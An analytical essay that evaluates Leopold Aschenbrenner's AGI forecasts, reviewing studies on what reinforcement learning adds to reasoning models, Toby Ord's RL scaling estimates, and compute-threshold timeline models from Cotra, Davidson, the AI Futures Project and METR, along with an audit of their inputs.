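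Two studies from late 2026 support the same view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model's single most likely answer got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 tries. But 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, and the study concluded that long training can add modest real improvements.

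*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.3% to 19.8%. With 256 tries per problem, the base model caught up, scoring 61.6% against the trained model's 61.4%. The researchers then generated answers with the base model, substituting the trained model's choice only where the two models had different most likely next tokens. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in a run with 16 tries per problem.

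The base model therefore needed only a few corrections, but they had to come at the right places. Making it start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain. A fixed rule that inserted "Wait", a word the trained model often used before checking its work, cut accuracy by more than half. The combined model also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 tries, significantly more than the trained model alone. So part of the trained model's apparent narrowness may come from how little its answers vary.

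### Where reinforcement learning adds something

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argued that it does, and reported that a model given prolonged reinforcement learning solved some problems its base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. Such results are hard to interpret because nobody knows everything a commercial base model was pretrained on.

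Abdulsalam et al. (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language. The language has rules for replacing short strings with single letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model learned single replacements in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to one letter, and the researchers rewarded it only for the correct final letter. They made the harder problems too long to solve within 256 tokens by applying one rule at a time.

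The base model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems in 1,024 tries, and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at those levels within 16 tries. It had learned to combine rules, turning "bae" directly into "a". These shortcuts were rare early in training and became more common than single replacements only after about 12,500 steps, so a shorter experiment would have missed most of the change.

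The researchers repeated the test on a 4-billion-parameter commercial model, which had to simplify logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved the longer problems, even in 1,024 tries. Afterwards, with 16 tries, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty. It also used a shortcut that no training problem had required, and applied it correctly in seven out of nine circuits.

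Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features associated with reasoning that were absent early in reinforcement learning and clearly present by the end. It also found many features that were present from the start and only grew stronger. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving the separate steps, because a model that gets better at each step can complete chains of steps that it couldn't before.

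### What the base model has to supply

The two sets of results are compatible if the effect depends on how close the base model already is to solving a task. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. On new problems in that range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 percentage points. Much easier or much harder training problems didn't have this effect.

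*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can fail when a model succeeds too rarely. Qu taught three small models two operations on strings of digits: moving the first digit to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit. All three could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a test problem that combined them. Reinforcement learning did not improve two of the models. The third rose from 0% to 48%, and Qu later found that before this training it had solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems within 64 tries. One of the other two reached 45% when Qu showed it 100 worked examples of the combined task before reinforcement learning.

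So the base model needs the component skills and must succeed at least occasionally before reinforcement learning can build a new ability from them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the wider debate unresolved but draws a similar conclusion. Most of the evidence comes from models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which answer each problem once and are graded on the answer. Leading labs use far more compute and train models to act over many steps, and public experiments provide little evidence about what happens at that scale.

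For long tasks, the line between eliciting and teaching is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose training raises a model's chance of getting each step right from 90% to 99%, that every step must be right, and that the steps are independent:

| Steps in the task | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 200 | less than one in a billion | 13% |

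On a 50-step task, the untrained model would usually succeed at least once in 256 tries, so a researcher would call the ability latent. On a 200-step task, it would almost certainly fail every time, and the same improvement would look like a new ability. For a forecaster interested in agents, the gain in reliability matters more than whether the ability is called latent or new. A base model that succeeds at a week's work once in 200 tries is no use as an employee, particularly if nobody can tell which try succeeded.

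### Reinforcement learning as a new kind of scaling

Aschenbrenner wrote that unhobbling often needs only a fraction of the compute used in pretraining. Within about a year, this was no longer true of reasoning training. In July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that the company had used as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. The chart may compare chip time rather than the number of arithmetic operations. Epoch AI's compute estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are less than 10% apart, so if Grok 4 started from Grok 3's base model, those estimates imply that its reinforcement learning used far fewer operations than pretraining.

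In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Increasing test-time compute 100-fold raised the score on an AIME test from about 20% to 80%. Increasing reinforcement-learning compute 100-fold raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement-learning line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for OpenAI's o3 fits this, rising from 26% to 88% over 4 OOMs.

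Ord then converted the result into pretraining. He took from Jones and Epoch AI the estimate that 3 OOMs of test-time compute are worth about 2 OOMs of training compute. This gives

6 OOMs of reinforcement learning ≈ 3 OOMs of test-time compute ≈ 2 OOMs of pretraining

Two OOMs of pretraining is roughly the step from one whole-numbered GPT model to the next. Labs could at first afford reinforcement learning's poor return on compute because they were spending almost nothing on it. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5, and each further tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly 10.

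Ord estimated that labs had increased reinforcement learning about a million-fold by October 2025, and he ruled out another million-fold increase. For Grok 4, another such increase would take about 5 × 10³² FLOP, roughly 3,000 times Aschenbrenner's projection for the largest training run at the end of 2030. The abstract of a later version, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, concludes that most further gains from this approach will require models to use many more reasoning tokens, which raises the cost of every answer.

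There is little evidence for the exchange rate. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of the o1 charts, and it has published training curves only for AIME problems. Ord checked the rate against other tests, on which o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. But the comparison is a valid check only if GPT-5 had 10 times as much reinforcement learning as o3, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it did.

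The comparison also treats reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as substitutes, but a base model eventually gets stuck, and its score levels off even if it uses more tokens. Reinforcement learning raises the score at which this happens, so a trained model may solve problems that its base model wouldn't solve with 100 times the tokens. Ord accepts much of this. He estimates that training let the first reasoning models use chains of thought about 30 times as long, and thinks this may be its most important lasting effect. But he worries that someone has to pay for the longer chains every time the model is used.

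The extra computation need not be permanent. A lab can have a model reason at length, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model to give them more directly. This is a form of distillation, the method that did expand a model's range in the experiments by Yue and colleagues.

The slope may also improve. Ord points out that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. A constant disadvantage would move the line to the right without making it flatter. But answers also get longer during training, which would flatten the line. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope, but a lab could partly avoid it by controlling the length of answers or finding better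 practice problems.

Ord expected perhaps one more jump from low-compute reinforcement learning, and progress has not visibly slowed since he wrote. METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast after October 2025 as before. Outsiders can't tell how much of that speedup came from reinforcement learning, so the speedup doesn't refute the exchange rate, but it does count against reading Ord's essay as a forecast of stagnation.

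Reasoning training now belongs in the compute row of the OOM count, since developers use a substantial part of their training compute on it. But a single total for training compute is misleading, because a FLOP of reinforcement learning and a FLOP of pretraining aren't interchangeable. The first few OOMs of reinforcement learning improved models while adding almost nothing to total compute. At Ord's rate, each later OOM has the same effect as only a third of an OOM of pretraining.

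### Any shortfall can be called a hobble

The term "unhobbling" is so flexible that when a model can't do part of a job, a defender of the forecast can always reply that the model has the underlying intelligence but is still hobbled. Aschenbrenner reasons this way about GPT-4, attributing most of its limitations to obvious hobbles. No failure could prove him wrong, because observers can't tell whether a model lacks an ability or just can't use it yet until someone unlocks it.

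His best defence is that he made a forecast anyone can check, even if the claim about latent ability remains vague. The essay names the hobbles of 2024 models and describes the AI remote worker that should exist by the end of 2027, though he concedes that unhobbling may fall short.

The claim could be tested with two measurements that Qu proposes taking before any post-training: how often the model completes the whole task in many tries, and how well it carries out each step when told what to do next. A model that does both well needs only unhobbling. One that can do the steps but never completes the task has to learn to combine them, and one that fails at the steps lacks part of the ability. The tests are imperfect, since some of Qu's models failed at an operation in isolation but used it correctly inside longer solutions. Using the tests would still require forecasters to say beforehand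 which abilities are latent.

### Memory and learning on the job

Long-term memory is the hardest item on the list to describe as a hobble. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (June 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models lack the basic human ability to get better at a job by doing it. An employee becomes useful over months by absorbing context and learning from mistakes. A user can rewrite a model's instructions, but the model itself doesn't improve with practice. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one.

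If Patel was right, models had no latent ability to learn on the job for unhobbling to release. A deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed, so it can't permanently learn from its work, and no prompt will change that. Developers would need a new training method, and nobody can predict from a trend in compute when one will be invented.

Aschenbrenner's answer to this problem is a long context, which works up to a point. At his rate of 240,000 tokens of thought a week, a context of a million tokens holds about four weeks of work, not counting any documents. A year of work would take around 12 million tokens. The model could write summaries and discard the rest, but it would then depend on having noted the right things, much like Patel's saxophone students.

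Patel became much less sceptical in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

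This does more to weaken the claim that an inability to learn on the job is a barrier to AGI than the claim that models have that inability. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a program can check the answers and a problem contains most of the context needed to solve it. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't show that a model can learn the habits of a particular office. But if models become as good as the best AI researchers without being able to learn on the job, they could help to invent that ability, and it would then matter much less whether 2024 models already had it in latent form.

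### The prediction about reinforcement learning

The strongest evidence for Aschenbrenner's view is that he predicted the main development of the following two years. Situational Awareness suggested in June 2024 that "a small amount of RL" might unlock long reasoning. OpenAI announced o1 about three months later, followed by agents that work through long tasks.

He was right about the direction and the method, when many people expected progress to come mainly from larger pretraining runs. He was also right about the size of the first step, if Ord is correct that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training cost of the earliest reasoning models. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues somewhat supports his idea that models lacked only a few skills, since changing 4% of the tokens recovered most of the gain.

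Aschenbrenner was wrong that a small amount of reinforcement learning would be enough. It became a second large training stage with its own returns to scale. By Ord's estimate, o3 had about 10 times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and within another few months xAI was apparently using as much compute for it as for pretraining. Developers also had to build large collections of practice tasks, which took time and money that the essay's forecast didn't include.

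## How is a count of orders of magnitude turned into a date for AGI?

A forecaster who expects 5 more OOMs of effective compute by the end of 2027 also has to estimate how many more OOMs AGI requires. AGI would arrive by then if it requires 5, but not if it requires 12. Nobody can measure this threshold before someone builds AGI, so forecasters estimate it indirectly. Aschenbrenner compares models with schoolchildren. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson start from the amount of computation in the brain. The AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, extrapolates from what models can already do.

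### From preschooler to high-schooler

Situational Awareness compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. Aschenbrenner counts 4.5 to 6 OOMs of effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He expects about as many more to produce another jump of the same size, from a smart high-schooler to someone who can outperform people with PhDs. He calls the comparison flawed, but it is the chapter's only link between OOMs and AGI apart from the addendum, where he spreads probability over many possible thresholds.

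School levels don't provide a unit for comparing the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 with the next one. If GPT-2 is a preschooler aged 4 and GPT-4 is a high-schooler aged 17, models aged 13 years between the two, and another 13 years would make the next model 30. But their age also grew by a factor of 4.25, and the same factor again would make the next model 72. Neither calculation is more correct. A 30-year-old expert also differs from a bright 17-year-old mainly through years of study and practice in one field, and a deployed model doesn't normally learn from its own work.

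The first jump also included unhobbling. GPT-2 was a base model, while most people used GPT-4 as a tuned chatbot, so the extra OOMs explain only part of the difference between them. Aschenbrenner accounts for this by expecting a second round of unhobbling, from chatbot to agent. The analogy therefore holds only if both rounds improve capability by about the same amount. If turning a chatbot into an agent is harder than turning a base model into a chatbot, the second jump will be smaller even if the count of OOMs is right.

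On the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues found, equal steps in log compute cut the loss by equal proportions, so any 5 OOMs of compute divide it by 10^0.25, or about 1.8. But the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in *AI scaling myths* (2024) that this describes only how well a model predicts the next word. Users care about what a model can do, they argue, and no law guarantees that new abilities will keep appearing as models grow. They saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI.

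Aschenbrenner replies that performance on many benchmarks follows compute just as predictably, if one finds the right graph. His example is OpenAI's result for GPT-4 on programming problems, where the mean log pass rate, which averages the logarithm of a model's chance of solving each problem, improved steadily over 6 OOMs of compute. If that chance rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, then to 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the graph shows three equal steps, but someone who runs the model once on each problem will notice almost nothing until the last. This answers the objection that scaling laws cover only next-word prediction, but it doesn't show what score a model would need to replace a programmer.

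Extrapolating a predictable trend can also produce a wrong forecast. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) extrapolated from model size and concluded that scaling alone would be an impractical way to solve the benchmark. The best score rose from about 5% to 50% within a year. Aschenbrenner fairly cites this against the sceptics, but the paper's forecast was itself an extrapolation from scale.

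### What did another OOM buy in GPT-4.5?

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the nearest thing to a public test of what more pretraining is worth. Epoch AI's assumptions about the hardware imply that it took 6 to 27 times as much training compute as GPT-4, or 0.8 to 1.4 OOMs. OpenAI's launch announcement compared it with GPT-4o, its standard chatbot at the time, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

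| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9% | 37% | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 31% | 38% | 61% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38% | 63% | 15% |

These are substantial gains over GPT-4o, and the gain over the original GPT-4, which scored about 40% on GPQA, is even larger. Many users were still disappointed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned that the model would not crush benchmarks. OpenAI charged programmers 30 times as much per input token as it did for GPT-4o, and stopped selling them the model within months.

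The table suggests why the reception was cool. Two years earlier, a 30-point gain on GPQA would have looked like a new generation of model. By 2025, users could compare GPT-4.5 with reasoning models, which did better on science, mathematics and programming at a much lower price. GPT-4.5 was clearly better only at factual recall, where a large network helps and reasoning doesn't. Epoch AI's rough estimate of how much reasoning training improves maths and science scores implies that OpenAI could have achieved about the same gain on those tests for far less money than it spent on scaling up.

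Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) draws a similar lesson from GPT-5. GPT-5 probably doesn't have a much better pretrained model underneath it, which is some evidence that OpenAI considered the returns to pretraining lower than those to reinforcement learning. That preference could reverse once reinforcement learning becomes expensive.

GPT-4.5 also had no reasoning training, so it can't show how much a larger base model helps once that training is added. The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest that it would help more. GPT-4.5 also added only about 1 OOM of compute, while Aschenbrenner forecast 5 OOMs of effective compute. It is therefore decent evidence against the idea that every OOM of pretraining feels like moving up a grade at school, but weak evidence about what 5 OOMs of effective compute would do.

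### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy forecasts "transformative AI" rather than AGI. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defines this as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

To get a date, she estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, then projected when a developer could afford that much effective compute. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes her estimate as a weighted average of several guesses, or anchors. One is the total computation that animal brains performed over the course of evolution. The central ones are based on a hypothetical neural network that computes about as much per second as a human brain.

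The compute needed to train such a network depends on its *horizon*, meaning how long it has to act before it gets feedback on whether it did well. If training takes a fixed number of rounds of feedback, compute is proportional to the horizon. A year is about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a one-year horizon requires about 7.5 OOMs more compute than a one-second horizon. Cotra gave weight to a wide range of horizons.

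Astral Codex Ten points out that the anchors hardly affect the final date, because the highest and lowest cancel out. A brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date as the average of all the anchors. This is true of the average, but anyone confident in a very short or very long horizon would get a very different date from the same model.

The growth assumption caused a larger error. According to the retrospective, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 OOMs, but later data from Epoch AI imply 10.7-fold, or 1.03 OOMs. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which they assumed to be 30% a year when it was closer to 200%. Cotra had taken her rate mainly from Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, then lowered it because she expected slower progress on a transformative system than on a narrow benchmark.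 She said she had spent less time on this number than on any other major part of the model.

Her report gave a median of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040, mainly because she had lowered the threshold from AI that could do most scientific work to AI that could automate most AI research. She thought the second would quickly lead to the first. She also thought AI research might need only short horizons.

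Cotra's forecast has no separate term for post-training. She counts any improvement that lowers the training compute required as algorithmic progress and leaves out the rest. Her evidence for the rate of algorithmic progress came from image classifiers, which have no chat tuning, tools or chains of reasoning, so her forecast was unlikely to account for gains from such methods.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

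*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) kept Cotra's distribution for the threshold and added the effect of AI on its own development. Its central estimate for the threshold is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, according to the forum summary *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so by that estimate AGI was about 12.5 OOMs away in 2020.

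Davidson was mainly interested in the last part of that distance. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess is that the second system needs 4 OOMs more effective compute than the first, though he considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. He then estimated the time in stages:

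1. With human investment alone, effective compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year at first and later by 0.4. At an average of 0.5, it takes 8 years to cross 4 OOMs.
2. A fuller model of investment, with more bottlenecks, raises this to 12 years.
3. Letting partly capable AI speed up research and the economy cuts it to 5 years.
4. Running the model many times with different assumptions gives a median of about 3 years.

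The feedback from AI therefore cuts the estimate by more than half. The median date for AGI is 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 that Davidson gives for Cotra's framework.

Davidson counts every kind of algorithmic progress as effective compute, so chat tuning and better reasoning methods raise the same number as a better optimizer. He treats test-time compute separately, letting developers make up for a weaker model by using much more compute to run it. Including unhobbling in the total is tidier than leaving it out, but it assumes that one multiplier can describe gains that vary hugely by task.

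The forum post *Takeoff speeds update* reran the model with newer inputs. It raised the assumed growth in effective compute from 2.5-fold a year to 12-fold, based on Epoch AI's figures. It also lowered the threshold from 10³⁶ to about 10³² FLOP, on the grounds that AI could probably already automate 1 to 10% of the tasks in AI research. The rerun puts full automation of the economy at around 2030, or 2035 under conservative assumptions.

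A simple division shows how much each change matters. This table starts from GPT-3 in 2020 and ignores both feedback from AI and any slowdown in investment:

| Threshold (FLOP with 2020 algorithms) | OOMs above GPT-3 | Date at 2.5x a year | Date at 12x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ | 12.5 | 2052 | 2032 |
| 10³² | 8.5 | 2042 | 2028 |

Faster growth alone brings the date forward by 20 years. Lowering the threshold by 4 OOMs brings it forward by 10 years if growth is slow but only 4 if it is fast. Researchers can measure the growth rate, at least roughly. The new threshold is harder to defend because it depends on a judgement about how much of a researcher's job AI could do at the time and a guess about how far it was from doing the rest.

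### A threshold from time horizons

The AI Futures Project abandoned the brain as a guide to the threshold. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) instead uses METR's *time horizon*, the length of programming task that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take.

The first milestone is an *automated coder*, an AI so good that a leading lab would rather dismiss all its programmers than stop using AI to write code. The forecasters work out how time horizons have grown with effective compute and choose the horizon that an automated coder would need. They use the trend to estimate how much effective compute models should need to reach that horizon. They then simulate when a lab will have that much, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's help with research.

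The required horizon and the shape of the trend are both partly guesswork. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough, or whether a horizon of 100 years would be needed. The second is 1,200 times as long as the first, a gap of about ten doublings, which would take over three years at the recent pace of one every four months. He also assumed that each doubling is easier than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Assuming plain exponential growth instead moved his model's date for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034.

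METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this sensitivity. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing just the one that sets how the difficulty of each doubling changes can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters, which makes it easier to check, but its assumptions could still be wrong.

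The December model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario the group had published in April 2025. In one comparison, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031, and very little of that shift came from new evidence about AI. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to research and contained a bug. Slower projected growth in compute and staff, the need for compute to run experiments, and changes to other parameters added about a year each.

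In this model, effective compute depends on what an AI can do, so anything that lengthens the time horizon, including reasoning training and better agents, raises it. By this measure, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 4 OOMs. Aschenbrenner's accounting would give about 1.6, with 0.4 from training compute and 1.2 from algorithms at his usual rate. A threshold from one forecast can't be compared with a count from the other, although both are in OOMs.

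### A threshold from coding speed

By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He did so partly because he now thought the coder would need a time horizon of one year instead of three. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

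In August the group added a method that depends less on such judgements. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading labs. If AI makes them U times as fast, the forecasters assume that U − 1 grows exponentially. The time until an automated coder arrives is then

t = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

where d is the doubling time of U − 1 and U* is the speed-up that an automated coder would give. Kokotajlo's estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a U* of 20. From 1 to 19 is 4.2 doublings, which take 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time gives:

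| Change | Wait in months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| An automated coder gives a 32-fold speed-up | 25 | September 2028 |
| The current speed-up is 4 (Anthropic staff survey) | 13 | September 2027 |
| The current speed-up is 1.04 (low end of a METR study) | 44 | spring 2030 |
| U − 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |

The threshold now matters much less than it did with time horizons, since choosing 32 instead of 20 changes the date by only four months. Today's value matters more, but it is poorly measured. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, while METR thought its own figures were too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part.

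The full model uses the coding speed-up to set the effective compute needed for an automated coder, then simulates progress as before. It can also set this requirement from AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue gave nearly the same date. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

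It also questions the whole approach, saying that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". The group's website now shows an index of benchmark scores by default instead of effective compute, but in the model, each OOM still adds the same number of points to the index.

Even colleagues who share a model can disagree widely. These were the three forecasters' overall views on the automated coder in August, assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress:

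| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasts give nearly the same earliest date for AGI. They differ mainly in how long AGI could take if the trends fail, which can't be determined from the trends.

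### The revision of November 2026

Three months later the group shortened its forecasts again, after METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of so large a speedup by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

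The new forecasts are for a harder milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*, a system that a company would rather rely on alone than use a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo's median for it was 2031 in December 2025 and the end of 2028 in August 2026. In November all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

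They used several methods, most of which no longer count OOMs towards a threshold:

- The first extends the recent improvement in research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, in a straight line. It gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the speed-up that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Anthropic has published figures on how much of its research AI does, and extending those gives late 2027.
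- The group also kept the August model but discarded every simulation in which AI was not speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In the remaining simulations, the median is February 2027. It is later if AI also has to have had an effect of only 1.2 times in May.

These methods agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on evidence from one company, so an error in that evidence would affect several of them at once. Discarding simulations also can't fix a faulty model. If METR's observation had a 4% chance under the model, the remaining simulations may match it for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation of the model's error and reached no firm conclusion. A figure near the bottom of METR's own range would also have been much more likely under the August model.

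Still, it was reasonable to move the date earlier. The December 2025 model had given a later date largely because it predicted that AI would help little with research before it could automate coding. Evidence that AI was already helping a lot removed one of the main reasons for the later date.

### Three OOMs of disagreement

With a constant growth rate, every conversion from OOMs to a date comes down to

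years until AGI = (OOMs needed − OOMs gained so far) / OOMs gained per year

Suppose one forecaster thinks AGI needs 5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4, and another thinks it needs 8. Both agree that effective compute has grown by 1 OOM a year since March 2023, so by December 2026 it has grown by 3.75. The table shows their dates if growth then continues, halves or doubles:

| Growth after December 2026 | AGI needs 5 OOMs | AGI needs 8 OOMs | Difference |
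|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM a year | March 2028 | March 2031 | 3 years |
| 0.5 OOMs a year | mid-2029 | mid-2035 | 6 years |
| 2 OOMs a year | mid-2027 | early 2029 | 1.5 years |

A slowdown delays the first forecaster's date by 15 months and the second's by more than four years, so it most affects forecasts that already put AGI far off. An acceleration brings the dates closer together, which is one reason why forecasters who disagreed about thresholds in August could agree on 2027 in November.

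Whether growth would halve depends on how compute and algorithms are related. If investment in chips slows and compute grows by 0.25 OOMs a year instead of 0.5, while algorithmic efficiency keeps growing by 0.5, the total falls only from 1 OOM a year to 0.75. The two forecasters would then be four years apart. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues for a stronger effect. In its model, researchers need compute for experiments as well as for training, and time horizons grow in proportion to the growth of compute, so halving compute growth also halves the growth of time horizons, as in the second row of the table. Its evidence is that OpenAI's research compute and the time horizons of its agents grew at nearly the same rate up to 2025, but two quantities that both grow exponentially would look related even if neither caused the other.

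A gap of 3 OOMs is small for this field. In the discussion *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Cotra gave 13 years, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave 40. If all three had expected steady growth of 1 OOM a year, Kokotajlo and Erdil would have been 36 OOMs apart on the threshold. No one believes they disagreed that much about the threshold, so part of the gap between their dates must have come from disagreement about whether growth would last, or whether more effective compute would be enough at all.

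## How well have the projections of 2023 and 2024 held up?

With about a year left before Aschenbrenner's deadline, his projections have held up fairly well. Among the inputs, the largest computing sites are on schedule, algorithms seem to have improved at about the pace he assumed, and the largest known training run is about half an OOM behind. The results are more uneven. Models have passed the exams he expected them to pass and have started to settle open problems in mathematics, but they can't yet do a colleague's job without supervision.

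### An audit of the inputs

In June 2025, a year after the essay came out, Nathan Delisle checked its numbers against public data. For training compute, Delisle drew a line rising from GPT-4 by 0.5 OOMs a year and measured how far later models fell from it. For algorithms and unhobbling, Delisle collected gains from published papers and converted them into yearly rates:

| Input | Delisle's estimate (OOMs a year) | Plausible range |
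|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 0.5, with single models up to half an OOM off the line | not given |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.55 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Unhobbling | 0.56 | 0.2 to 0.9 |

Delisle concluded that the evidence roughly supported Aschenbrenner's pace. The estimates for algorithms and unhobbling are much weaker than the table suggests.

For algorithms, Delisle multiplied cautious estimates of the gains from better optimizers (1.5), mixture-of-experts designs (2) and better data (1.2) to get a factor of 3.6, or 0.56 OOMs. The most optimistic published figures gave a factor of 10.8, or 1.03 OOMs. Delisle spread these gains over "the 15 months since GPT-4", but GPT-4 had come out 27 months earlier. Over the correct period, the gains come to between 0.25 and 0.46 OOMs a year, below the projected rate.

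The gains are also doubtful. Some were measured on small models and may not be as large at full scale. One reader objected that few optimizers with impressive reported savings get used in big training runs. Two of the papers, on the Lion optimizer and a mixture-of-experts design called the Switch Transformer, appeared before GPT-4, so OpenAI could already have used their ideas in it. The later estimates of about threefold yearly progress are better evidence that the algorithm entry is on track.

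Delisle also reports that Aschenbrenner expected unhobbling to add half an OOM a year, but the main text of the chapter on counting OOMs gives no yearly rate for it. The reported rate also conflicts with Delisle's statement that the three inputs together should add about 1 OOM a year, since three inputs at half an OOM each would add 1.5.

The unhobbling estimate also mixes units. For example, reinforcement learning raised a DeepSeek model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, which Delisle counts as a 4.5-fold jump, but a score 4.5 times as high isn't equivalent to 4.5 times the compute. Delisle admits that combining gains this way isn't rigorous, so the close match between 0.56 and 0.5 means very little.

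The audit's hardware figures are firmer, but they show the risk of checking too early. In mid-2025, the largest known training jobs used 100,000 to 150,000 H100s, while the trend implied about 300,000. Delisle estimated that they were up to half an OOM behind. By mid-2026, the largest sites had caught up.

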